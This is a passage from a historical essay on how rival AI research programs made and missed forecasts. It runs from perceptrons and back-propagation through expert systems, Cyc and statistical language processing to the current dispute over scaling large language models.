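Rosenblatt continued his work with little money. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, made grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to back symbolic AI. For a decade from 1964, ARPA supplied about 75% of American funding for AI. According to Communications of the ACM, it supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review, and J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty and later returned there. Computers were also scarce, and the SRI group had none for simulating networks until 1964.

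Charles Rosen, who led the SRI group, said it took him up to two years to sell the robot to ARPA because some people there disliked perceptrons and knew his team had worked on them. A theorem can't explain that delay, which came from the bad reputation of perceptrons.

In a later article, Olazaran argues that the official reading of the debate, that networks had to be abandoned, resulted from symbolic AI's rise as an institution. The thesis goes further and treats technical superiority as a result of a controversy ending, never the cause. That claim is too strong, because no funding agency could have made the four conditions for exclusive-or consistent, and three capable groups had failed to train hidden layers while they still had money. Denicoff and Marshall Yovits, the Navy official who first funded Rosenblatt, both doubted that a larger grant would have changed much. But the interviews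 do support the narrower claim that the failure to find a way to train hidden layers in the 1970s was poor evidence that none existed, since very few people were looking for one after 1966.

Berkeley (1997), in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism*, also doubts that Minsky and Papert's book was solely responsible for the decline of neural network research. Symbolic programs were producing better demonstrations at the time. One of them, STUDENT, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English, and no neural network had done anything as impressive. A young researcher could have stopped working on networks for that reason without having read the book.

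Berkeley's claim that the two camps became hostile only later is less convincing. Minsky did build a learning network in 1951, and he went on proving theorems about networks after 1969. But Rosen remembered Minsky's group regarding SRI's networks as "a waste of time", and Papert admitted to "some hostility" in the research behind the book, partly because he thought misleading applications of networks were wasting money. Papert insisted that the main motive was to understand which tasks suit which machines. Everybody quoted here was recalling events from twenty or thirty years earlier and had a reputation to protect, so the dates when projects closed are better evidence than anyone's account of motives.

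### Back-propagation, 1986

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method for training hidden units. Paul Werbos had described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people had noticed.

Rosenblatt's units were hard to train in layers because they were all-or-nothing. A small change in a weight usually did nothing at all, and then at some point flipped the output, so there was no way to tell whether a change was helping. Back-propagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The network answers an example, and the program measures the error E, for instance the squared difference between the answer and the correct one. It then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction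 that reduces the error:

change in w = −η × ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, hidden units come to detect whatever helps the output units.

Exclusive-or was an obvious test for back-propagation, and Papert reports that one small network learned it after 2,232 rounds of training. He asks whether it is more impressive that the network learned or that it took so long. Back-propagation also lacks the guarantee that Rosenblatt had proved for one layer, since it can stop at weights that no small change improves even when much better ones exist. Minsky and Papert had wondered whether anyone would find a powerful learning theorem for multilayer networks, but the networks became useful without one.

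Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In 1988 an official at DARPA (formerly ARPA) described the technology as "more important than the atom bomb". A study for the agency led to a proposal to spend $390 million over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months.

In the same year, Papert and Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, made opposite forecasts about whether the new networks would keep working as they grew. Papert warned that networks "scale very badly", and that their supporters were relying on toy problems without analysis showing that the results would hold at a realistic size. Fields said DARPA was betting that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", though he admitted that no theory supported this. Papert was right that the evidence was thin,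 but Fields's forecast turned out to be better.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Also in 1988, the journal *Cognition* published the best-known objection to the new connectionism, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. Their argument starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system explains this easily, because both thoughts contain the same three symbols in different positions, and any process that can handle one arrangement can handle the other. A network might learn the first thought and not the second, because nothing in its design connects them. Fodor and Pylyshyn said that a network that did connect them would just be a way of running a symbolic system on different hardware.

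Paul Smolensky and others replied with networks that could represent structure. In Smolensky's scheme, one list of numbers stands for "John" and another for the role of lover. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other gives a pattern that stands for John in that role, and the network adds these patterns to represent the whole thought. Fodor answered that such a network could have the right structure but didn't have to, so the scheme didn't explain why human thought always has it.

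Tests decades later partly supported each side. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands. Networks that had learned "jump" alone and "twice" with other verbs, as in "walk twice", almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that a standard network did about as well as people on similar problems after practising on a long series of small invented languages. So Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that being a network doesn't guarantee the ability to combine known words in new ways. Anyone who concluded that networks could never acquire this ability made a bad forecast, but the 1988 paper was mainly about what would count as an explanation, and it is too vague to score as a forecast. The dispute has continued over language models.

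### Computer vision before and after ImageNet

By the 2000s the main resistance to neural networks in computer vision came from other users of machine learning rather than from symbolic AI. Most vision researchers applied machine learning to features that people had designed by hand, such as counts of edges pointing in each direction. Networks that learned their own features had been reading handwritten postcodes since 1989. But the standard photograph collections had only thousands of labelled examples, and hand-designed features usually did at least as well on them, so a researcher in 2008 had good evidence for preferring hand-designed features.

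Some of the resistance to neural networks went beyond what the evidence justified. In 2012 Yann LeCun, who had built the postcode readers, withdrew a paper from the field's leading conference after poor reviews. In a letter to the organisers, he complained that reviewers had treated the system's learning all its features as a weakness, even though it beat published results on three standard tests. An angry author's account of a single set of reviews is not enough to establish how common this attitude was.

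The ImageNet contest settled the matter later that year. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and a system got a test photograph right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used back-propagation to train a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights, which took five or six days on two graphics processors. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry.

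Even then, Ross Girshick and colleagues recalled in 2014, vision researchers at the contest's workshop "vigorously debated" whether the network's success at labelling whole photographs would carry over to finding objects within them. Girshick and his colleagues, who included Jitendra Malik, a leading figure in the older style of vision research, ran the established test for that task and improved on the previous best score by more than 30%. Within about two years of the contest, most entrants were using neural networks, though Bao and colleagues found that researchers who had done well with older methods were slower to switch.

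### Errors about oneself and errors about the rival

The clearest errors in this record are the symbolic camp's forecasts about its own program. Simon gave dates and missed them all, in some cases by decades. Lack of resources does not explain these misses well, because symbolic AI had most of the money and the best access to computers. The optimism was not universal either. Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus were attacking these promises in the 1960s.

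The symbolic camp's pessimism about networks is harder to blame on commitment. Minsky was right about single-layer networks. He and Papert were wrong about multilayer networks, but so were many people who wanted them to succeed. Widrow, Nilsson and Rosen had spent years on networks and gave up before *Perceptrons* appeared. If a program's supporters and opponents are equally pessimistic, the problem is probably just hard. The 1988 warning about scaling is better evidence that commitment made researchers pessimistic about a rival approach, because by then many others had looked at the same results and were joining the field.

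Neural network researchers were also too optimistic about their own approach, at least about how soon it would succeed. They made few checkable forecasts about symbolic AI. Rosenblatt told *The New Yorker* in 1958 that digital computers "lack creativity", but this claim is too vague to score, and modern neural networks themselves run on digital computers.

Any verdict on these forecasts also depends on when one judges them. Someone who said in 1969 that multilayer networks would achieve little in the next fifteen years would have been right, and in 1980 Minsky and Papert's judgment looked excellent. People retell the story now because neural networks succeeded, and few histories follow the other approaches that AI researchers dropped in the 1960s and never revived.

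The lack of computing power excuses some of these errors but not others. Nobody could have trained the 2012 network in 1969, because there were no graphics processors or collections of a million labelled photographs. But Papert himself said that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease". If so, a small group with a modest grant and the right idea could have shown, within about a year of the book's publication, that the extension was not sterile.

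## Expert systems, Cyc and the statistical turn in language processing

While neural networks were out of favour, symbolic AI had its first commercial success with expert systems. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human experts, usually in long interviews. Three rules for repairing cars might be:

1. If the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
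2. If the battery is flat, recharge it.
3. If the battery is leaking, do not recharge it.

Given a dead engine and dim headlights, the program applies rule 1 and adds "the battery is flat" to its facts, which lets it apply rule 2. If the battery is also leaking, rules 2 and 3 give opposite instructions, so the builder has to add an exception to rule 2 or give rule 3 priority.

Three rules form only three pairs that could conflict, but n rules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for a hundred rules. Most pairs never interact, but whoever adds a rule has to check to be sure, and the person who wrote an older rule may have left the company. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check customers' orders for computers. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had 6,200 rules, which form more than 19 million pairs, and that about half of the rules changed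 every year. It still worked well, but it was becoming harder to modify.

Some system builders gave each rule a number for how certain it was. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) describes people adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly outweigh another. The practice becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

Expert systems also failed badly outside their specialty. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes John McCarthy's complaint that these systems usually don't recognise their own limitations. Douglas Lenat liked to tell the story of a skin-disease program that diagnosed a rusty car with measles.

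### Forecasts during the boom

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford had led some of the first successful work on expert systems and co-founded two companies in the field when he wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They forecast that building expert systems would dominate computing by the 1990s, and urged America to match a ten-year Japanese program. The home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1983) described the book as "a call to arms". The forecast was wrong, although rule-based programs survived under other names. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that companies in the 1990s called much the same thing "business logic".

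Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that carry out many steps of logical reasoning at once. Shapiro (1992) recalled that ten years earlier he had summarized the goal as building systems for "the major computer applications of the next decade". The planners hoped for machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

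The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five computer models built by the project, the largest with 512 processors, and describes the system as the world's fastest of its kind. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports a cost of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. But the major applications of the 1990s ran on ordinary processors, and the hoped-for translator never appeared.

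Sympathetic evaluators then found other reasons to call the project a success. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was putting together the plan. According to Watkins, *The New York Times* credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Both may be right, but almost any project that spends $400 million on computer science will train some engineers.

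### The 1984 panel

Some researchers were already nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by describing a worst case for 1989, in which the Defense Department's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project and every start-up fail, and researchers rename their projects because nobody will fund AI. Some people were already calling this scenario the "AI Winter". McDermott said he didn't think it, or even a milder version, was very likely, although the panel is famous as a warning.

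Something like a milder version of this happened. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999, according to Communications of the ACM.

The other panelists disagreed about what was coming. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among companies but thought government funding would hold up and probably grow. John McDermott, who had built XCON, the field's best-known product, was among the least worried. He argued that disappointed customers would become better informed rather than turn against AI. Roger Schank, who worked on language at Yale, expected disaster. He predicted that big companies would staff AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, get little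 from them, and complain to senior officials in Washington. Schank's forecast was the closest to what happened.

Schank had learned from a bad forecast. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had answered that he thought he could do it in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now thought that even fifty years might not be enough. Charniak worked on similar problems, so the main difference between them may have been that the plans were Schank's. This is only one anecdote, and Schank told it because Charniak had turned out to be right.

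### Cyc

Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter by hand into a computer what everybody knows, such as that people have to be awake to eat. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it had enough of this knowledge.

The 1985 plan for Cyc was unusually specific. A one-volume encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At one paragraph per person per day, entering them all would take about 150 person-years, and Lenat and colleagues allowed roughly a decade. They expected each article to require dozens of new common-sense entries at first, but only one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They also said they would rethink the entire project if, after a few years, Cyc could not represent an example of each of 400 types of article.

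The forecast about new entries cannot be scored because the team changed its aim, deciding that the facts an encyclopedia leaves out mattered more than those it contains. Lenat's later forecasts are easier to check. The 1991 date in the table appeared in *Scientific American*, and Lenat gave the 2001 dates to journalists.

| Date | Lenat's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a one-volume encyclopedia entered within about ten years | Abandoned when the team changed its aim |
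| 1991 | By 1994 or 1995, Cyc learns more easily by reading than from its staff | Wrong |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for reading and machine learning in the next ten years | Wrong for Cyc |
| 2001 | Cyc holds 100 million assertions by 2007 | Wrong: it had about 30 million in the early 2020s |
| 2001 | By about 2011, Cyc has learned everything humanity knows | Wrong |

By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and written about a million assertions. In a history of the project excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc went on general sale around 2016, when MIT Technology Review published *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, but it never reached the point of learning mainly by reading.

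Lenat readily changed his mind about details. His team replaced the language it used for assertions, stopped assigning them numerical certainties, and gave up looking for a single theory of time or causation. In Lakatos's terms, he revised the protective belt but never the hard core, the claim that enough hand-written knowledge would let a machine learn on its own. When the machine failed to do so by the date he had predicted, he predicted a later one, always within about ten years.

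Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had begun Cyc "knowing we had little chance of success" and seeing no alternative. If that is true, Cyc was a reasonable long shot, but people who heard only his forecast dates could not have known he saw it that way. In another article that year, he wrote that general artificial intelligence was in sight.

Cyc still has defenders, though their claims don't make the dates Lenat predicted any more accurate. Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, told Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods can capture significant portions of common sense. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* treats whether AI needs something like Cyc as an open question thirty years after Lenat raised it.

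Lenat was also too pessimistic about other approaches. He wrote in 1995 that existing methods for language understanding and machine learning "would probably never scale up". He said that statistics could not determine who "they" were in the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". In 2019 a neural network trained on ordinary text, and then on similar puzzles, got 90% right on a standard test of such sentences. Lenat knew machine learning firsthand, having built well-known learning programs in the 1970s and early 1980s and watched them run out of discoveries.

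### Speech recognition without understanding

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He argued that people understand speech largely because they know what a speaker is likely to say, so a general-purpose machine would need something like a native speaker's knowledge of the language. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition for several years.

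Pierce had also chaired the committee whose 1966 report led to deep cuts in American funding for machine translation. Church (1991) quotes the report's advice to support computational linguistics, including work on statistics, as a science and not to judge it by any foreseeable contribution to practical translation.

In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM found a cheap substitute for a native speaker's knowledge. Given a recording A, its program looked for the words W that maximise

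P(W) × P(A | W).

P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words, which the program estimated by counting how often each word follows the words before it in a large collection of text. Suppose the sounds fit "grey tape" slightly better than "great ape", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but "great ape" is ten times as common in text. The program then calculates that "great ape" is 10 × 0.4/0.5, or eight, times as probable, without using any information about what the words mean.

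IBM's best source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could take dictation.

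Pierce was right that sounds alone are not enough to recognise speech, and his view that nobody could build a practical general-purpose recogniser held for more than twenty years. But he wrongly assumed that only something close to human knowledge could supply what the sounds lacked. He had no competing speech program to protect, so commitment to a rival program doesn't explain that mistake.

### The reception of statistical translation

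In the late 1980s the IBM group used the same idea for translation. It treated a French sentence F as a garbled version of an English sentence E, and looked for the E that maximises P(E) × P(F | E). The group gave the system no rules of French or English grammar, and estimated P(F | E) from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

The statistical approach went against what many linguists believed. Noam Chomsky, the most influential of them, had written in 1969 that the notion of the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless one", although he was discussing how to explain language rather than how to build a translator.

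In 1988, Peter Brown and his IBM colleagues submitted a paper on their statistical method to COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference. An anonymous reviewer wrote that the field had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". COLING accepted the paper anyway, so the reviewer did not speak for the whole field. Brown and his co-author Robert Mercer made the review public at a workshop in 2013.

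Brown also met a hostile audience at a panel at Carnegie Mellon University that year. Somers (1990) admits that he "joined the attack", mainly by asking where the linguistics was, even though IBM's early results were not significantly worse than those of more orthodox systems. In hindsight, he thought the critics had missed the point. IBM was testing assumptions that translation researchers had relied on since 1966, and twenty years of work based on them had brought only slight improvement. Somers's account is better evidence that rivals were pessimistic than LeCun's complaint about his reviewers, because Somers was one of the critics.

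The critics were partly right about the near future. Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, conceded that IBM's system had done better than many sceptics expected, but said it had not equalled SYSTRAN, an older system based on hand-written rules and dictionaries. In official American tests that year, IBM's translations read slightly more fluently than SYSTRAN's but conveyed less of the meaning. Google used SYSTRAN for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system.

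Opinion in the wider field changed faster than the translations improved. Armstrong (1994) describes statistical methods as already standard in speech research, and Communications of the ACM says that statistical parsing, which works out the grammar of sentences, had become mainstream by about 1992. Charniak, who had warned Schank about promising too much, became a leading researcher in statistical parsing. Linguists who had dismissed the IBM paper in 1988 therefore saw younger colleagues using similar methods within a few years.

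Jelinek was as dismissive of linguists as they were of him, and joked that his systems improved every time he fired a linguist. His camp was as committed to statistical methods as the linguists were to hand-written grammar, but its low opinion of hand-written grammar turned out to be a good forecast of which method would win.

### Two outsiders who predicted failure

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the applied mathematician James Lighthill were the best-known critics of symbolic AI. Dreyfus began his attack in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and continued it for decades, sometimes with his brother Stuart. Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973. The table gives their main forecasts, including the inaccurate ones.

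| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Early successes of symbolic AI will not lead steadily to human-level intelligence | Right |
| 1986 | Dreyfus brothers | Expert systems will not match human experts in most fields | Mostly right, though a few did in narrow tasks |
| 1988 | Dreyfus brothers | Neural networks will not generalise as people do without something like human needs and a human body | Wrong: language models learned to do much of this from text |
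| 1992 | Dreyfus | Cyc will not capture common sense, because it is mostly skill rather than facts | Right that Cyc would fail |
| 1973 | Lighthill | The general-purpose robot is a mirage | Right for decades, but he gave no date |
| 1973 | Lighthill | Programs will succeed only where people build in detailed knowledge of the problem | Right until the 2010s, when a program mastered chess and Go from the rules alone |
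| 1973 | Lighthill | AI will split into practical automation and the study of the brain | Half right: it split into specialities, but they kept many methods in common |

Both men forecast symbolic AI better than Feigenbaum or Lenat did. Someone who expected every approach to fail would have made the same correct forecasts, but Dreyfus distinguished between approaches. In 1988, he and his brother argued that neural networks deserved the kind of chance symbolic AI had already had. The brothers were right to take them seriously but underestimated how much networks would achieve.

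Dreyfus was an outsider to AI, but he was not neutral. He taught the philosophy of Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, which holds that understanding grows out of skills and a body. He would have had to reconsider that philosophy if a bodiless machine running on rules had acquired common sense. It led him to both his good forecast about Cyc and his bad one about neural networks.

Lighthill had less at stake, but his report influenced the outcome because Britain cut its AI funding after he wrote it. The cuts could have made his pessimism look wiser than it was. American laboratories provide a rough comparison. They kept working on robots with far more money and did not produce a general-purpose one in the next thirty years either.

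## The dispute over large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting each next word in an enormous body of text. Jelinek's group at IBM predicted words by counting them, whereas these models adjust billions of weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and its chatbot ChatGPT made the technology famous in late 2022. AI researchers disagree about whether training ever larger networks on more data will produce general intelligence. Doubters think machines also need something else, such as explicit symbols, a model of the physical world or a new way of learning. Nearly everyone in the argument now uses neural networks, so the research programs have more in common than the rivals of 1969 did.

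Supporters of scaling often cite a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next word. The loss falls smoothly as the number of weights, N, grows:

L ∝ N^(−0.076).

Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, if it also gets enough data and computing time. The pattern held for models ranging from under a thousand weights to more than a billion. But nobody can calculate from the loss whether a model will be able to prove a theorem or tidy a kitchen, so a supporter and a doubter can accept the same formula and still give a funding agency opposite advice.

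### Who has worked on what

Yann LeCun, who built the postcode readers, now works on world models, which predict the consequences of actions so that a machine can plan. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build these models at his own company, AMI, and considers language models a dead end. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studied how children learn grammar, wants to combine networks with symbols, a position that developed from Fodor and Pylyshyn's. François Chollet wrote Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, and designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests reasoning on unfamiliar problems. His company, Ndea, works on machines that write their own programs.

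On the other side, Geoffrey Hinton helped popularise back-propagation and thinks language models understand what they say. Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Elon Musk founded xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman ran the chatbot company Inflection before moving to Microsoft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is between the two sides, since he has often said general intelligence may need a breakthrough or two beyond scaling.

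Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Supporters of scaling like to quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were a dead end, because they learn from what people have written and not from the results of their own actions. The two opinions are consistent, since a model that learns from text relies on human knowledge.

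Almost all of these people have money or reputation at stake. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun warned of a "big bubble explosion" at the big laboratories while raising $1 billion for his own approach. The money can't be the origin of his opinion. Gizmodo quotes him saying that he had argued for world models since at least 2016, and he kept criticising language models while his employer, Meta, was building them. Amodei likewise believed in scaling before he had a company to promote. This looks more like Van den Steen's selection effect, in which people join the program they already rate highly, than like financial interests creating their opinions, although the investments may have made both men slower to change their minds.

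### Eleven predictions

Each forecast in the table comes from one of the people above, who made it in public before the outcome was known. Each describes something an outsider could check, and either has a date, concerns a particular system or predicts that something will never happen. Nobody has more than three entries. These criteria still leave some choice about which forecasts to include, so the table can show what kinds of mistake each side makes but not how often. "Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as fact.

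| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Hinton, supporter | It is "completely obvious" that AI will do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most | Wrong at five years; at ten, right about reading many kinds of image but not about the whole job |
| January 2022 | LeCun, doubter | A model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong: chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
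| May 2022 | Marcus, doubter | In 2029, AI will still fail at least three of five tasks: following a film, following a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning published proofs into checkable form | Not yet due, but AI can already do the last |
| December 2022 | Marcus, doubter | GPT-4 will still hallucinate often | Right |
| December 2022 | Marcus, doubter | Nobody will be able to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs | Mostly wrong: developers were doing so within months, with some errors |
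| June 2023 | Suleyman, supporter | Hallucinations will be "largely eliminated by 2025" | Wrong |
| August 2023 | Amodei, supporter | In two or three years, a model could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Right, at least in text |
| April 2024 | Musk, supporter | AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | Wrong: by April 2026 it beat experts at some tasks but could not do most jobs |
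| December 2024 | Chollet, doubter | OpenAI's o3 model will probably score under 30% on the next version of ARC | Right: the released model scored about 3% |
| January 2025 | LeCun, doubter | Within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Not yet due |
| March 2025 | Amodei, supporter | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Wrong for software in general, though Amodei said it came true for many teams at Anthropic |

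The supporters who were wrong mostly expected something too soon, as Simon and Lenat had, and some of it arrived later or in part. The doubters who were wrong underestimated what a model would be able to do. So the table shows supporters being too optimistic about their own program and doubters too pessimistic about a rival one, as one would expect if commitment distorts forecasts. But the doubters who were right had an easier task, because Marcus and Chollet were forecasting the faults of models that already existed or were about to appear, while Hinton and Musk were forecasting years ahead.

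Some well-known failed forecasts also look less damning when compared with what others expected at the time. A commenter on Marcus's newsletter accuses LeCun of having said that a program like AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, was unlikely, two weeks before DeepMind revealed it. Another reader replied that anyone without inside knowledge would have thought the same, because the problem had been open for decades. If the reply is right, LeCun's forecast mostly reflects the difficulty of Go and is weak evidence of bias on his part.

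### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto, Hinton predicted that AI would read images better than radiologists and said people should stop training radiologists. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, recalls that Sutton and another leading researcher, Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected. Gans distinguishes the prediction from the advice about training.

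Hinton's advice was bad. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400. The average American radiologist's salary in 2025 was $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A doctor who ignored Hinton and began five years of specialist training in 2017 would have finished in 2022 with excellent prospects.

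Whether Hinton's prediction came true depends on what "better than radiologists" means. Knowable Magazine credits him with foresight, because AI now matches or exceeds radiologists at some of their work, even as their numbers grow. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His outer limit of ten years passed in November 2026. By then the forecast held for many image-reading tasks but not for the whole job, which includes talking to other doctors, choosing scans and carrying out procedures.

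Hinton knew his own research program as well as anyone, but his forecast compared neural networks with radiologists, whose work he knew much less well. This gap in his knowledge could therefore have caused the error, even if he had no wish to see neural networks win. He could easily have corrected it by asking a few radiologists how they spent their day.

### What a language model could "never" do

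In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Given a prompt about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, the model gave the total as "five trophies". The blogger Scott Alexander used the list in *My Bet* (2022) to describe a cycle in which sceptics find tasks that a model fails, a larger model succeeds at them, and the sceptics move on to harder tasks that supposedly require real intelligence. Marcus, however, has said that his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not fix hallucinations or bad reasoning. That claim has held up much better than the individual examples.

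LeCun has a more general argument, which he summarised in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). A language model writes one word at a time, and each word has some small chance, e, of taking the answer off course. If there is no way back, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is

(1 − e)^n.

If each word has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being free of errors and a 5,000-word answer has less than a 1% chance, so long pieces of reasoning should nearly always fail.

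The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. If a model makes an error on one word in 1,000 but corrects 99% of those errors, the rate of lasting errors is one in 100,000 words, and a 5,000-word answer has a 95% chance of containing none. Later models learned to check their work and backtrack, which is why they can write much longer chains of reasoning than LeCun's formula implies.

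The same arithmetic complicates a result that Marcus welcomed in 2025. Researchers at Apple gave language models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew. Marcus argued in Communications of the ACM that even the newest "reasoning" models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they had trained on.

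The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. A player who makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, and never corrects it, solves five discs (31 moves) 97% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. So a sudden collapse doesn't prove that the player can't reason. Apple's team had a partial answer, because the models also failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves, which a small, steady error rate doesn't explain.

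Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve, without a mistake, the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the models one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. A supporter can say that language models solved the puzzle, but Marcus could fairly object that an ordinary program divided up the task, counted the votes and kept track of the discs.

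### When both sides claim the same success

Most leading systems now combine several methods. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, strengthening whatever led to correct answers. To answer a question, the system may reason at length, compare several attempts, search the web or run a program it has written. In the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, Marcus discusses why the "just scale it" hypothesis "is quietly being abandoned". Supporters of scaling can answer that *The Bitter Lesson* named search and learning as the two methods that scale, so developers who add more of both are following Sutton's recommendation.

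Both sides of the dispute could take o3's result on Chollet's ARC puzzles as support for their views. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing time. Chollet called this a real breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching through possible solutions in words, a kind of search he had long said machines needed. This was a guess, because OpenAI had not published the details. A researcher at OpenAI described o3 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

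One way to divide the credit is to remove a component and see what still works. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with a system that wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with models that wrote ordinary prose and used no proof checker. A separate symbolic system therefore turned out to be unnecessary for contest mathematics. But both companies had relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the result does not support the forecast that predicting text would be enough.

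LeCun's position shifted as these results came in. In May 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that language models "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", as Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* reports. In October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, he told an audience in Seoul that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but that most of the real world is much less predictable. In Lakatos's terms, LeCun has changed the protective belt of his program but kept its hard core, the claim that intelligence needs a learned model of the world.

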